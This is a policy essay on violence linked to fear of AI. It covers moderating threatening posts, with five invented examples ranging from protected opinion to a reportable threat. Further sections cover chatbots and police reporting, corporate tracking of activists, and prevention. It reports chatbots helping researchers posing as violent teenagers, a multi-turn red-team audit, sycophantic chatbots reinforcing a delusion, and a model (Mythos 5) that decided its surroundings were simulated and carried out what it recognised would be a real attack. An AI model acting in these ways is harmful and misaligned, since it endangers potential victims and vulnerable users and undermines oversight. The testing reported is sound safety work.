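A platform can also leave a post up but stop recommending it to strangers. YouTube did this in 2019 with videos that came close to breaking its rules, and reported that Americans then spent 70% less time watching such videos through recommendations from channels they did not subscribe to. This protects people who were not looking for the material but has less effect on committed viewers. A 2023 study of about 1,200 Americans by Annie Chen, Brendan Nyhan and colleagues found that extremist channels got most of their views from subscribers and people who followed links. Reduced recommendation suits posts that celebrate an attack without calling for another, but using it on every warning about extinction would suppress a political opinion.

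Platforms can also show users a message that directs them to help. In 2016 Google's sister company Jigsaw and the firm Moonshot placed advertisements beside searches for Islamic State propaganda, linking to videos that undermined the group's claims. About 320,000 people watched the videos over eight weeks, for an average of under two minutes each. Nobody measured whether the videos changed anyone's mind. Someone who searches for ways to hurt an AI executive could see a crisis line and a page on lawful campaigns. This would cost little, but there is no evidence yet that it would prevent an attack.

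### Why posts about AI are hard to judge

"AI will kill us all" is a lawful opinion, and a filter that looked for talk of mass death would catch Altman's own warnings.

Threats often look like jokes, and many are jokes. In *Watts v. United States* (1969), a young man had told a rally that if the army made him carry a rifle, the first man he wanted in his sights was President Johnson. His listeners laughed. The US Supreme Court held that the remark was crude political exaggeration and overturned his conviction. Under *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), prosecutors must also show that a speaker was at least reckless, meaning he knew others might well take his words as a threat of violence and went ahead anyway.

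American law has a separate test for incitement. *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969) protects speech in favor of violence unless the speaker intends to cause imminent lawbreaking and is likely to succeed. Private companies can set stricter rules, and most ban praise of violence even when a court would protect that speech.

Platforms' rules on terrorism also depend heavily on lists of banned organizations. GIFCT's database initially covered groups on a United Nations sanctions list. Daniel Moreno-Gama allegedly acted alone, and no government lists PauseAI or Stop AI as a terrorist group, nor should any. Moderators therefore have to judge each post by its content and by what else its author has done.

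#### Five invented posts

These examples run from protected opinion to a threat that a platform should report.

1. "Superintelligence will kill everyone and these companies know it. Shut them down." This is protected opinion. It makes a forecast and asks for a policy, and the ordinary meaning of "shut them down" is political. The platform should leave it alone.
2. "Every AI CEO is a murderer. I hope they never sleep well again." This is abusive and may make other people angrier, but it threatens nobody. The platform could stop recommending it. If the author keeps sending it to one executive, rules on harassment apply.
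3. "Somebody should Luigi the whole board lol." The author is calling for a killing, possibly as a joke. A court would probably protect the post, but a platform should remove it because some readers may not find it funny. A moderator should then look at the author's other recent posts. If they are all jokes, a warning is enough.
4. "One gate burned and they panicked. Burn another this weekend. Reply if you're in." This asks other people to commit a crime soon and tries to recruit them. Lawyers could argue about whether a weekend is imminent, but a platform doesn't need to wait for them. It should remove the post, keep a copy, suspend the author and tell the police.
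5. "Watched his house again last night. He won't see Monday." If the context identifies the target, this is a reportable threat. The author claims to have watched a real person's home and gives a deadline. The platform should contact the police immediately, and adding "lol" would make no difference. In the European Union, social media companies have a legal duty to report a suspected crime that threatens someone's life or safety.

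A filter for the word "kill" would flag the first post and miss the fifth. Context can also matter, since the third post is much more worrying if its author asked the day before where a board member lives.

### Chatbots and users who plan violence

Unlike social media sites, chatbots can reply. In late 2025 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, and CNN tested how ten popular chatbots replied to researchers posing as 13-year-old boys who showed an interest in violence. The researchers worked through 18 scenarios. These included school shootings, religious bombings and assassinations of prominent people, according to the center's summary, reposted in beSpacific's *Killer Apps*.

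Eight of the ten chatbots regularly helped the imaginary attackers. One of them, DeepSeek, ended a conversation about rifles with "Happy (and safe) shooting!", according to Security Management's *For Violent Attackers, AI Chatbots Prove Dangerously Helpful*. Snapchat's My AI and Anthropic's Claude refused most of the time, and Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* reports that only Claude reliably discouraged the attackers. Even Claude, the most cautious chatbot, refused in only 68.1% of cases, and it tried to talk the user out of violence in 76.4%.

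The supposed users in the test were children who had signaled violent intentions, so the chatbots clearly failed by helping them, regardless of how useful the information was. The test doesn't show that the chatbots provided anything an attacker could not have found with a search engine.

A later test suggests that persistent users can still get harmful material from chatbots. In May and June 2026, researchers held 420 long conversations with four chatbots in English and French, trying to draw out material covering six categories of harm from a Canadian bill. They succeeded in 145 conversations, or 35%, according to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Online Harms AI Audit*. The chatbots differed widely. When the researchers put one request to all four, Google's Gemini supplied the harmful content, Claude refused every version of the request, Meta's chatbot blocked the conversation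 and ChatGPT fell in between. The 35% can't be compared directly with the CCDH results because the six categories include more than violence.

OpenAI announced further limits on October 30, 2026. ChatGPT will give all users less detail about past mass attacks, and teenagers will no longer get practical information about weapons and security systems. It will also be able to end a conversation automatically if the user seems fixated on violence (Constantin, *ChatGPT teen safety*, 2026). In December, a coalition of American prosecutors urged AI companies to expand their safeguards against people using chatbots to plan gun violence (ABC News, *Prosecutors want safeguards to stop AI chatbots from encouraging gun violence*, 2026).

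### Agreeable chatbots and delusions

A chatbot can also do harm by agreeing with someone. Developers train models partly on users' ratings, and people tend to rate agreement highly. The result is sycophancy, a tendency to tell users what they want to hear. OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT in April 2025 because it flattered people too much.

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Myra Cheng and colleagues found that eleven AI models approved of users' actions about 50% more often than people did, even when users described deceiving or harming someone. In experiments with 1,604 participants, people who discussed a personal conflict with an agreeable model became surer that they were right, less willing to make peace, and more trusting of the model.

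Those participants were not delusional, and the evidence about delusional people comes from individual cases. Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late* describes a man who came to regard ChatGPT as his best friend. The chatbot reinforced his belief that his mother was spying on him and trying to poison him, and he killed her and then himself. The case can't show what he would have done without the chatbot. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of its weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. With 800 million users, that was about 560,000 people a week, nearly all of whom would never hurt anyone.

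A chatbot would have difficulty responding well to someone in psychosis who fears superintelligence, because part of what he says may be reasonable. Suppose he writes that AI could wipe out humanity and that he alone has been chosen to stop it. A good answer would acknowledge that serious researchers share his worry about extinction, but would not accept that he has been chosen. It would also ask how he has been sleeping and whether someone he trusts is nearby. A model that tends to agree with users might accept both claims. He would probably stop listening if the model dismissed both.

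### When developers call the police

OpenAI's rules on calling the police attracted attention because it did not report Jesse Van Rootselaar, a Canadian teenager whose ChatGPT account its automated system flagged in June 2025. Employees reviewed the account and banned it, but told nobody outside the company. About eight months later, Canadian police allege, Van Rootselaar killed eight people and injured about 25 in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, before committing suicide (Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026)).

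OpenAI said it had not reported the account because it had not found "credible and imminent planning". In a letter to Canada's AI minister, OpenAI vice president O'Leary (2026) wrote that the company would report the same account under its current rules, which no longer require a user to mention a target, a method and a time. OpenAI had started to loosen its criteria before the shooting, but the case led it to make new promises, including direct contacts with Canadian police. O'Leary also disclosed that Van Rootselaar had opened a second account after the ban. OpenAI discovered it only when her name became public, so the ban had not kept her off ChatGPT or warned anyone.

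OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) describes the current procedure. Software flags a conversation, and a trained employee reads it in context. The most serious cases go to a fuller investigation, with advice from mental health experts where needed. OpenAI notifies the police if it sees an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others". It used nearly the same phrase before the shooting, so the change is in how reviewers apply it.

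OpenAI says it made more than 200 reports to police between July and September 2026. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, so this is at most about one report per million users. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) points out that the company gave no breakdown by outcome and no figure for any earlier quarter. OpenAI has promised to publish its first report on the subject in early 2027.

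#### Three reports by Anthropic

Two of the three publicly known reports by Anthropic concern threats against the company. In August 2026, a user told Claude on a Friday afternoon that he had bought a rifle, and named Dario Amodei as his target. Anthropic banned him and told San Francisco police the following Tuesday morning. He said he had been joking, and by early September police had not arrested him. *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) relays this from The San Francisco Standard.

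The threat in the second case had nothing to do with AI. A Florida woman allegedly told Claude early one Saturday that she would "shoot up" a sheriff's office, and the next night that she had a new gun. Deputies arrested her at home after Anthropic reported the chat (Constantin, 2026, *‘You are never truly anonymous’*). She faces a second-degree felony charge (Wilkins, 2026, *Anthropic Reports User to the Police*). She told investigators she used Claude as a diary.

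In the third, a South Korean man who disliked Claude's answers threatened on November 24 to blow up Anthropic's headquarters. Anthropic immediately told the FBI, which asked Korean police for help. Officers searched his apartment on December 2, with a tactical unit on standby, and found nothing dangerous. He said he had been swearing at the chatbot as a joke. *Korean police visit man's home after bomb threats made on Claude* (Moon, 2026) adds that police were still considering whether a threat made only to a chatbot can be a crime.

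None of the three is known to have had a real plan. It was still right to report them, because nobody could have known from the messages whether they had one, and a false alarm does much less harm than a killing. But the two threats against Anthropic took four days in San Francisco and eight in South Korea to reach the officers who could act on them, which would have been far too long if either man had meant to carry out his threat.

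According to The American Prospect, Anthropic also declined to show police the messages in the San Francisco case, citing internal policy. Common Dreams rightly objects that officers could not judge the threat for themselves. Once a company has given police a user's name, withholding his messages does little to protect his privacy and makes it harder for him to show that he was joking.

#### A better rule

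Reporting users to the police has drawbacks even when officers behave well. According to an essay on Canadian law professor Michael Geist's site, michaelgeist.ca (2026), making companies liable for failing to report private conversations would create its own risks. A company that feared lawsuits would report almost everything, and armed officers would visit many people who had only been venting. People frightened by their own thoughts might stop telling anyone about them, including a chatbot that could have pointed them to a doctor.

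Anthropic's privacy policy allows it to disclose information in an emergency that involves a risk of death or serious injury. Brinsa objects that the company's policies don't specify who decides, how quickly or by what standard. A fair rule would have reviewers look for behavior, such as naming a real target, trying to get a weapon or setting a date. Fear of AI or hatred of AI companies should never be enough to justify a report. The company should report a serious case within hours, hand over only the relevant messages, and publish how many reports led to an arrest, medical help or neither. A company has an interest in the decision when the threat is against its own staff, so an outsider should review those cases afterwards.

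### Whether a chatbot could talk someone out of violence

Conversations with an AI can change firmly held beliefs. In *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs Through Dialogues with AI* (2024), Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. A version of GPT-4 then argued against that evidence over three rounds. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the effect was just as large two months later. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the model's claims and rated 99.2% of them true. In a follow-up study by the same group, the effect disappeared when the model had to argue without facts.

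Chatbots can also use the same skill to mislead people. In a later experiment, Costello and colleagues told a model with its safeguards removed to argue for conspiracy theories. The model raised people's belief in them about as much as it could lower that belief when arguing against them.

These results are not a reason to build a chatbot that talks people out of fearing extinction. That fear is not a conspiracy theory, and fact-checking cannot settle whether it is justified. An attempt by an AI company's own chatbot would look like propaganda, and it might confirm the suspicions of someone who already distrusts the company.

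Some of the beliefs that lead from fear to violence are easier to check. A person may think that OpenAI would stop if Altman were gone, or that no legislator has ever proposed a ban on superintelligence. A chatbot could describe what happened when OpenAI's board fired Altman in 2023 and point to the bills now before Congress. That part of the method could plausibly work here. But the method would do little for someone driven by rage or psychosis, and the experiments measured only volunteers' beliefs, so they don't show how it would affect the behavior of people in a crisis.

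Nobody has tested this on people who are considering violence over AI. OpenAI's plan to end conversations automatically could make it harder to try, because the chat would close just when the user started talking about hurting someone. Ending the chat makes sense if the user is asking for help with an attack, but if he is asking whether to carry one out, ChatGPT should keep talking to him, argue against it and offer to connect him with a crisis counselor.

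## What AI companies and governments can do

AI companies and governments have to stop a handful of people from attacking anyone without interfering with millions of critics. Companies have spent heavily on protecting their leaders but have been slower to give critics a lawful way to influence what the companies build. Nobody has measured whether giving critics this influence would prevent violence.

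### Security for leaders and staff

Anthropic spent $2.75 million protecting Dario Amodei in 2025, more than four times his base salary, and another $1.29 million protecting his sister Daniela, the company's president. These figures come from the company's filing to go public, as reported in *Anthropic spent $2.75 million guarding Dario Amodei last year* (Lin, 2026). Other technology companies spend more. Meta, for example, provided about $22.5 million for Mark Zuckerberg's security that year.

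Ordinary employees also receive threats. In April 2026 a man who had applied to Anthropic under a false name allegedly threatened online to harm employees' children because he believed the company had stolen his work. In June a customer who wanted a refund wrote that he would come to the office with his pistol. Neither man is reported to have mentioned extinction, so a security team that looked only for people who fear superintelligence would have missed both.

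It is hard to say how fast the danger is growing. Liferaft, a security intelligence firm, says digital threats against AI executives and data centers rose sevenfold between late February and May 2026. But Liferaft sells protection against such threats, and the period includes the attack on Sam Altman's home, which set off a lot of angry talk. The rise in threatening posts could also come from fairly few people.

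#### Threat assessment teams

Lubrano recommends that technology companies assess threats and improve security for their leaders and staff. A threat assessment team usually includes security staff, a lawyer, someone from human resources and a mental health professional. It collects reports about someone whose behavior is worrying, finds out what that person has done, decides how to respond, and checks later whether the response worked. The response can be a conversation, a call to a relative or a call to the police.

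An incident at Anthropic's San Francisco office shows why this takes judgment. On April 15, 2026, five days after the attack on Altman's home, a man followed an employee through the lobby doors and showed a guard an envelope with a top executive's name on it. *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives* (Ellis, Elinson and Li, 2026) reports that he said the executive was "going to be killed" and that he needed to warn someone. Police made no arrest. He may have been making a threat, passing on something he had heard, or suffering from a delusion, and a team would need to find out which before deciding what to do about him.

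Threat assessment teams that waited for explicit threats would miss most attackers. In *Assassination in the United States* (1999), Robert Fein and Bryan Vossekuil examined 83 people who had attacked prominent Americans or come close to it. Fewer than one in ten had sent a direct threat to the target or the police beforehand. Teams therefore also look for behavior such as repeated attempts to approach someone.

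In Britain, police officers and psychiatric nurses work together at the Fixated Threat Assessment Centre, a government unit opened in 2006 to assess threats to politicians and the royal family. David James and colleagues reported in 2010 that 86 of the first 100 people the unit considered a moderate or high concern had a psychotic illness. Most of them later received hospital or community treatment, and the unit lowered its level of concern in 80 cases. The unit rated its own success, and nobody knows how many of the 100 would have attacked anyone. But treatment helped people who were ill whether or not they were dangerous, which is a good reason to copy the approach.

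#### The risk of moving attacks to other people

Guarding chief executives could lead attackers to choose someone easier to reach. There is good evidence that this effect, called target substitution, happens. *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies* (Enders and Sandler, 1993) analyzed international terrorism between 1968 and 1988. Metal detectors in airports reduced hijackings, but kidnappings and assassinations increased. Assassinations also rose when embassies were fortified, although there were fewer sieges. Fein and Vossekuil likewise found that some attackers had considered several targets and dropped one who seemed too hard to reach.

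Protecting one target rarely shifts all the violence to others. In 2009, Rob Guerette and Kate Bowers reviewed 102 evaluations of measures against ordinary crime. They found signs that crime had moved elsewhere in 26% of their observations. In 27%, crime also fell in places the measures did not cover. Guarding executives is therefore probably worthwhile overall, though it could leave researchers, receptionists and local officials facing more of the remaining danger.

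The shooting at Ron Gibson's home in Indianapolis suggests that local officials are at risk. A city councillor who votes on a data center has no corporate security budget, and the company that wants to build it has no obvious duty to protect them. Police could offer councillors a security review before a contentious vote, and developers could pass on any threats they see.

Hiding home addresses would protect many people at little cost. New Jersey passed Daniel's Law after a gunman killed a judge's son at the family's home in 2020. The law lets judges, prosecutors and police officers demand that websites remove their home addresses. Companies could pay to have addresses removed for every employee who wants it, since the document attributed to Daniel Moreno-Gama listed investors and board members as well as chief executives.

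The guards also need protection. They met Moreno-Gama at OpenAI's doors and the man with the envelope at Anthropic's. The American Prospect reported that guards at both companies authorized a strike in September 2026 over stalled pay talks, and that their union's president asked who could live in San Francisco on $22 an hour. A company makes a mistake if it spends millions on its chief executive's safety but has trouble keeping the lobby guards who protect everyone in the building.

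For buildings and power supplies, Lubrano recommends backup systems, so that the loss of one site does not bring down a whole network. An attack on power cables in Berlin in January 2026 cut power to 45,000 homes and 2,000 businesses. Backup lines would have protected those residents.

### The report that Anthropic was tracking activists

On September 9, 2026, The American Prospect reported that Anthropic was building an extensive system to monitor people who oppose the rapid development of AI. The next day, Krištopaitytė (2026) wrote in *Anthropic is developing a surveillance system to track anti-AI activists* that the company listed activism as a "global threat".

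One of the three sources of evidence was a 2025 podcast in which two of Anthropic's security managers talked with the head of Samdesk, a company that alerts clients to events such as protests. One manager, Keon Ellison, said that Samdesk had warned Anthropic an hour ahead that a protest would start earlier than planned. Anthropic sent a visiting executive by another route to a hotel's service entrance.

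The second was a job posting from August 2026 for an intelligence specialist, with a salary of $180,000 to $230,000. The specialist would track and investigate "global threats", and the posting's examples included terrorism, crime and activism. The third was Anthropic's statement to The Wall Street Journal in July that it used a "person-of-interest process" to follow worrying behavior over time and notice when it got worse. The Journal reported that Anthropic was already tracking several of the people involved in incidents it later reported to the police.

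Anthropic did not respond to The American Prospect's request for comment. *Yapay Zekâ Devinden Tartışma Yaratan Hamle* (Ulaş, 2026), a short article on a Turkish culture site, reports that the company denies the claims. Anthropic's managers had publicly described some of these practices, so any denial would presumably concern the purpose of the practices.

The evidence shows that Anthropic follows protests near its executives, keeps records on some people and considers activism a subject for its intelligence staff. It neither shows nor rules out that the company infiltrates groups or keeps files on peaceful campaigners. Any attempt to prevent an attack involves acting before a crime, so The American Prospect's name for the approach, "pre-crime", makes it sound stranger than it is. The job posting is the worrying part, because it lists activism, which is lawful, alongside terrorism without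 indicating that the specialist should treat them differently.

#### The case for watching

A company that ignored warning signs would be risking its employees' lives. People who attack public figures often approach them or tell someone else first, and several minor incidents can form a pattern that is clear only to someone who kept a record. Mother Jones (2026) reports that local police knew of worrying behavior by Jesse Van Rootselaar before the Tumbler Ridge shooting. OpenAI knew about Van Rootselaar's ChatGPT account, so each had information that the other lacked.

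Lubrano told AFP that "lone wolves" is a misleading name for people who attack tech figures, because they are "embedded in some sort of digital ecosystem" (Dawn, *Resentment around AI spurs violence against tech figures*). If so, some warning signs will appear in public forums before anyone receives a threat.

#### The case against watching lawful critics

The same argument could justify watching every forum where people worry about AI. That would be screening people by belief, which produces far too many false alarms.

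Keeping files on protesters would also do harm. Jonathon Penney found in *Chilling Effects* (2016) that visits to Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects fell after Edward Snowden revealed US mass surveillance in 2013. People who had every right to read those articles apparently became afraid to. Someone who thinks Anthropic keeps a file on protesters may stay away from a lawful protest, and so lose contact with people who would argue against violence.

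Companies also have a conflict of interest, because even nonviolent critics threaten their profits. During the protests against the Dakota Access oil pipeline in 2016 and 2017, the pipeline's owner hired the security firm TigerSwan. Documents published by The Intercept in 2017 show that the firm compared the protesters, many of them Native Americans worried about their water, to jihadist fighters. Nobody has reported anything like that about an AI company, but a security team hired to protect staff can easily end up helping its employer in disputes with peaceful critics.

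Fear of lawsuits also pushes companies to report too many people. Law professor Eric Goldman says in Common Dreams' *Anthropic Building a 'Pre-Crime' System to Surveil Anti-AI Dissenters, Investigation Shows* that this pressure grows as AI companies become more hated.

#### Where to draw the line

A company can know when and where a protest will happen without recording who is there. Ellison's hour of warning was useful for planning a car journey and didn't require anyone's name. If executives always used the service entrance, critics could fairly complain that nobody in charge would face them, but they would be objecting to rudeness rather than surveillance.

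A company should keep a file on a named person only if that person has done something such as making a threat, following an employee or trying repeatedly to get into a building. Membership in PauseAI or a gloomy post about extinction should never be enough. The company should delete the file once the concern has passed. Each year it should let an outsider inspect a sample of files and publish what share of them were about people who had only protested. Anthropic could also replace "activism" with "threats of violence" in its job postings.

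### The accountability gap

Security measures don't address the reasons people are angry. Lubrano cites a recent theory that some of this anger turns violent because of an "accountability gap". AI systems spread decisions across so many people and machines that nobody is clearly responsible for a decision that hurts someone. A worker who loses her job to software, or whose benefits claim is rejected by a computer, can't find anyone who chose to do this to her, so she may direct her anger at a visible person or building, such as a famous chief executive or the nearest data center. According to the theory, violence becomes more likely when people see the harm as real and believe they have no lawful way to remedy it.

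A 2026 case shows why responsibility can be hard to assign. In a September letter to Anthropic about incidents involving its models, Rep. Casar's office quoted the company's account of one model, Mythos 5. The model had correctly worked out that publishing a software package would be a real attack if its surroundings were real, but then convinced itself they were simulated. Anthropic took about three months to notice the earliest incident and began looking two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. No employee seems to have wanted an attack, and nobody can put a model on trial. But a company can be sued or fined, so a gap in responsibility exists mainly where the law permits one.

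The theory explains anger over lost jobs or benefits better than it explains fear of extinction. People who think superintelligence will kill everyone can easily name who is responsible, because AI companies' chief executives announce their plans in public. But they lack a way to hold anyone responsible before the harm happens, and they could not sue after an extinction.

Some research supports the wider claim that people are more likely to turn to violence when they are harmed and have no other remedy. James Piazza's *Poverty, Minority Economic Discrimination, and Domestic Terrorism* (2011) found more domestic terrorism in countries where minorities faced economic discrimination. Quan Li's *Does Democracy Promote or Reduce Transnational Terrorist Incidents?* (2005) compared 119 countries and found fewer international attacks where more people took part in democratic politics, but more attacks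 where the government's power was more limited. Political openness apparently gives people an alternative to violence and makes it harder for the state to stop those who choose violence.

Like the models of radicalization, the theory fits almost any attacker in hindsight. At most, grievances and closed channels are part of the background against which a few people turn to violence for other, more personal reasons.

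### Measures that could open lawful channels

If the belief that no lawful action can work contributes to violence, companies and governments could weaken that belief by making lawful action more effective. Several such measures were under way in late 2026.

#### Outside evaluators

In October 2026 Anthropic gave six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* compares the six to the examiners that regulators station inside banks. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in METR's reports but cannot veto the reports. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, all four publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

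These arrangements let the public hear from people who have seen inside the companies but don't work for them. METR has already criticized a company that hosted it, calling Anthropic's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" in a review published in October.

That review might reassure a frightened reader that somebody competent is watching, or it might confirm his worst fears. The second reaction is more likely if the evaluators can describe a danger but nobody has to act on it. Bank examiners, by contrast, are backed by a regulator that can close the bank. Evaluators would do more to counter despair if a government agency had to respond to their findings.

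#### Dissent by staff

Employees often know about problems before anyone else. They can resign in protest, as Jacob Coxon did, but they then lose their income and access, so companies need ways for employees to object while keeping their jobs.

OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026 shows how relations between an AI company and its safety staff can break down. The company said that Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni had broken its rules on sensitive information, in what it called a "breach of trust". The three dispute this. Korbak told the Associated Press he had been told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and said that talking to METR was his job. The researchers fear that the company's messages about the dismissals have discouraged open disagreement about safety. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not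 about safety concerns or speaking out".

Outsiders can't tell who is right without seeing what the researchers shared. A company must be able to dismiss people who leak secrets, including any that would make its models easier to steal. But it should not be the only judge of whether a safety researcher's conversation with a safety evaluator was a leak. An independent arbitrator who could read the messages in private would be fairer to both sides, and employees would have more reason to trust the decision.

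California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 bans retaliation against certain employees who report catastrophic risks to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or managers who can deal with the problem. The ban does not cover reports to outside evaluators. Adding approved evaluators to the list of recipients would fix this weakness.

#### Public consultation

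Lubrano wants companies and governments to involve critics of technology in discussions about its effects. Anthropic tried something like this in 2023 with the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit. They asked about 1,000 Americans which principles a chatbot should follow, and Anthropic trained an experimental model on the answers. The participants could influence how the model behaved, but not the decision that frightens people most, which is whether to build superintelligence.

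Being heard can matter even to people who don't get their way. In a 1990 experiment by Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley, students had to meet a work target set by an experimenter. Students who could give their opinion before the target was set thought the process fairest, and those who could speak only afterward still thought it fairer than students with no say did. A laboratory target is trivial compared with human extinction, however, and people who suspect a consultation is for show may end up angrier than before.

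Consultation is likely to help more with data centers, because a council can still change or refuse the plan. Residents need to see the expected effects on power bills and water before the vote, and officials should say in writing which objections they accepted.

#### Binding rules

A company can withdraw a voluntary promise as soon as keeping it becomes expensive. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development unilaterally under certain conditions. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, an independent research group, said the company was giving up a "veneer of safety" it had used to market itself. Khlaaf thinks Anthropic has always focused too much on possible future catastrophes and too little on present harms. Critics who disagree about extinction can therefore agree that promises are not enough.

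Companies say they want government involvement too. In a policy framework meant mainly for the US federal government, Anthropic (2026) wrote that no actor can build society's resilience to attacks alone. Unlike a framework, a law would give the public rules that courts could enforce and that a company could not change by itself.

A law should place responsibility on the company and its senior officers, since they are already well known. Requiring companies to publish the names of the engineers behind each decision would identify who is accountable, but it would also give attackers a list of targets. A regulator can keep a confidential record of those names instead.

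#### Whether concessions reward violence

An attack is a poor reason to refuse a measure that peaceful people had already wanted for years. If governments refused such measures, a single firebombing could block any reform. Some people will object that changing policy after an attack teaches others to attack, which would be a good reason to refuse an attacker's demands. Governments can reduce this problem by acting before there is more violence and by giving the public reasons for the change that are unrelated to the attacks.

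No study has measured whether evaluators, staff protections, consultations or AI laws reduce violence. Attacks are too rare for a simple comparison to show an effect, and a person in acute psychosis is unlikely to follow the details of how AI companies are evaluated. Researchers could at least survey people who are frightened of AI before and after a law passes, asking whether they think lawful action can work and whether they think violence is justified. Meanwhile, officials should adopt these measures because they make AI safer or fairer, and treat any reduction in violence as an added benefit.

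### Prosecuting threats and attacks

Prosecution keeps dangerous people away from their targets and shows everyone else that the law applies. In *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), the criminologist Daniel Nagin concluded that the likelihood of getting caught deters crime far more than the length of the sentence. Police therefore do more good by following up threats quickly than legislators do by lengthening sentences that are already long. San Francisco police classified the April posts threatening employees' children as a terroristic threat but arrested nobody.

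A visit from an officer and a clinician may be enough when someone has made a threat but taken no steps to carry it out. If there is evidence of preparation, prosecutors should bring charges. They should base the charges on what the person did, because a jury in an arson or attempted murder trial doesn't have to decide whether fear of AI is an extremist ideology. Lawmakers should be wary of creating a special offense for attacks on AI companies, since critics of the 2006 Animal Enterprise Terrorism Act feared that it would be used against protesters.

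### Prevention programs

Governments also try to reach people before they commit a crime. Prevent, the British program that refers people to Channel's mentors, is one of the largest such efforts. The Home Office counted 8,778 referrals in England and Wales in the year to March 2025, and about one in six became a Channel case. Most people referred had no identified ideology.

The case of Axel Rudakubana shows the danger of organizing such a program around ideology. Teachers referred him to Prevent three times between 2019 and 2021, and officials closed the case each time. In July 2024 he murdered three girls at a dance class in Southport. A government review published in 2025 found that officials had paid too much attention to the absence of a clear ideology. Someone who fears superintelligence and talks about killing might not fit the usual categories either. Prevent should accept him because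 he talks about killing, and would have no reason to accept someone who only fears superintelligence.

The United States relied on grants to local organizations through an office in the Department of Homeland Security. ProPublica reported in 2025 that the office had lost most of its staff. There is little evidence that such prevention programs work, so nobody can say how many attacks the cuts will allow. But the cuts make it harder for a worried parent or activist to find help without first going to the police.

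School threat assessment has better evidence than most prevention work. In a trial reported in 2012, Dewey Cornell and colleagues randomly assigned 40 American schools to start using a standard procedure for assessing students' threats or to wait a year. In schools using the procedure, students who made threats were more likely to get counseling and less likely to receive a long suspension. The trial was too small to show an effect on serious violence. Governments could fund similar trials for adults and measure whether people get treatment, keep their jobs and stop making threats.

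### Warnings against securitization

Lubrano warns that treating opposition to AI as a security threat could make violence more likely, because it would seem to confirm what extremists believe about the state. Lubrano also objects to the US government's 2026 counter-terrorism strategy, which makes far-left terrorism a top priority and calls Europe an incubator of terrorism. Europol attributed 36% of terrorist attacks in Europe in 2025 to left-wing and anarchist attackers, but they mostly damaged property and seldom killed anyone. Attackers who hate technology also come from the far right or from no movement at all.

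#### How US officials have talked about AI's opponents

After the attack on Altman's home, San Francisco's district attorney, Brooke Jenkins, asked the country to reflect on "often incendiary rhetoric" about AI, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. She did not say whose rhetoric she meant. The phrase could cover a death threat, an honest forecast or an executive's warnings, and a prosecutor should specify which she means.

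The Associated Press reported that in September 2026 President Donald Trump called the fear that AI could destroy humanity a "hoax". He dismissed the belief but did not call the people who hold it dangerous, so this was not securitization. It could still do harm, because it gives frightened people less reason to think the federal government will listen to them. By November, according to Reuters, Trump was saying "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China.

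A presidential memorandum that Trump signed a year earlier, in September 2025, is more worrying. *Countering Domestic Terrorism and Organized Political Violence* directs federal investigators to look into networks behind political violence, which it associates with views including "anti-Americanism, anti-capitalism, and anti-Christianity". Opposition to AI is not on the list, but the memorandum treats broad opinions as signs of danger, and a later official could add another. A careless investigator might already consider a campaigner anti-capitalist for wanting to shut down some of the country's most valuable companies.

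#### What research says about repression

Repression sometimes reduces violence and sometimes increases it. In his 2007 review *State Repression and Political Order*, the political scientist Christian Davenport reported that studies had found nearly every possible effect of repression on dissent, including no effect.

Studies of particular conflicts mostly give governments reason for caution. Gary LaFree, Laura Dugan and Raven Korte examined six British measures against political violence in Northern Ireland between 1969 and 1992. The risk of attacks fell after only one of them, a large army operation in 1972, and rose after some of the others. In *Moving Beyond Deterrence* (2012), Dugan and Erica Chenoweth studied Israel's actions towards Palestinians between 1987 and 2004. Terrorism increased or did not change after repressive actions, and generally decreased after conciliatory ones.

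There are exceptions. Jason Lyall found in 2009 that Chechen villages shelled by Russian artillery later had about 24% fewer insurgent attacks than similar villages that were not shelled. Brutality can evidently reduce attacks for a while, though no decent government would want to adopt it for that reason.

All of these conflicts involved armed organizations with many supporters, and no such organization opposes AI. Harsh policing of AI's critics would therefore offend many peaceful people without defeating an armed group. Some effects could still be similar on a smaller scale. If police raided PauseAI because Moreno-Gama had posted on its server, its moderators would have less reason to call the police about the next worrying message, and the moderators may be the only people who see it.
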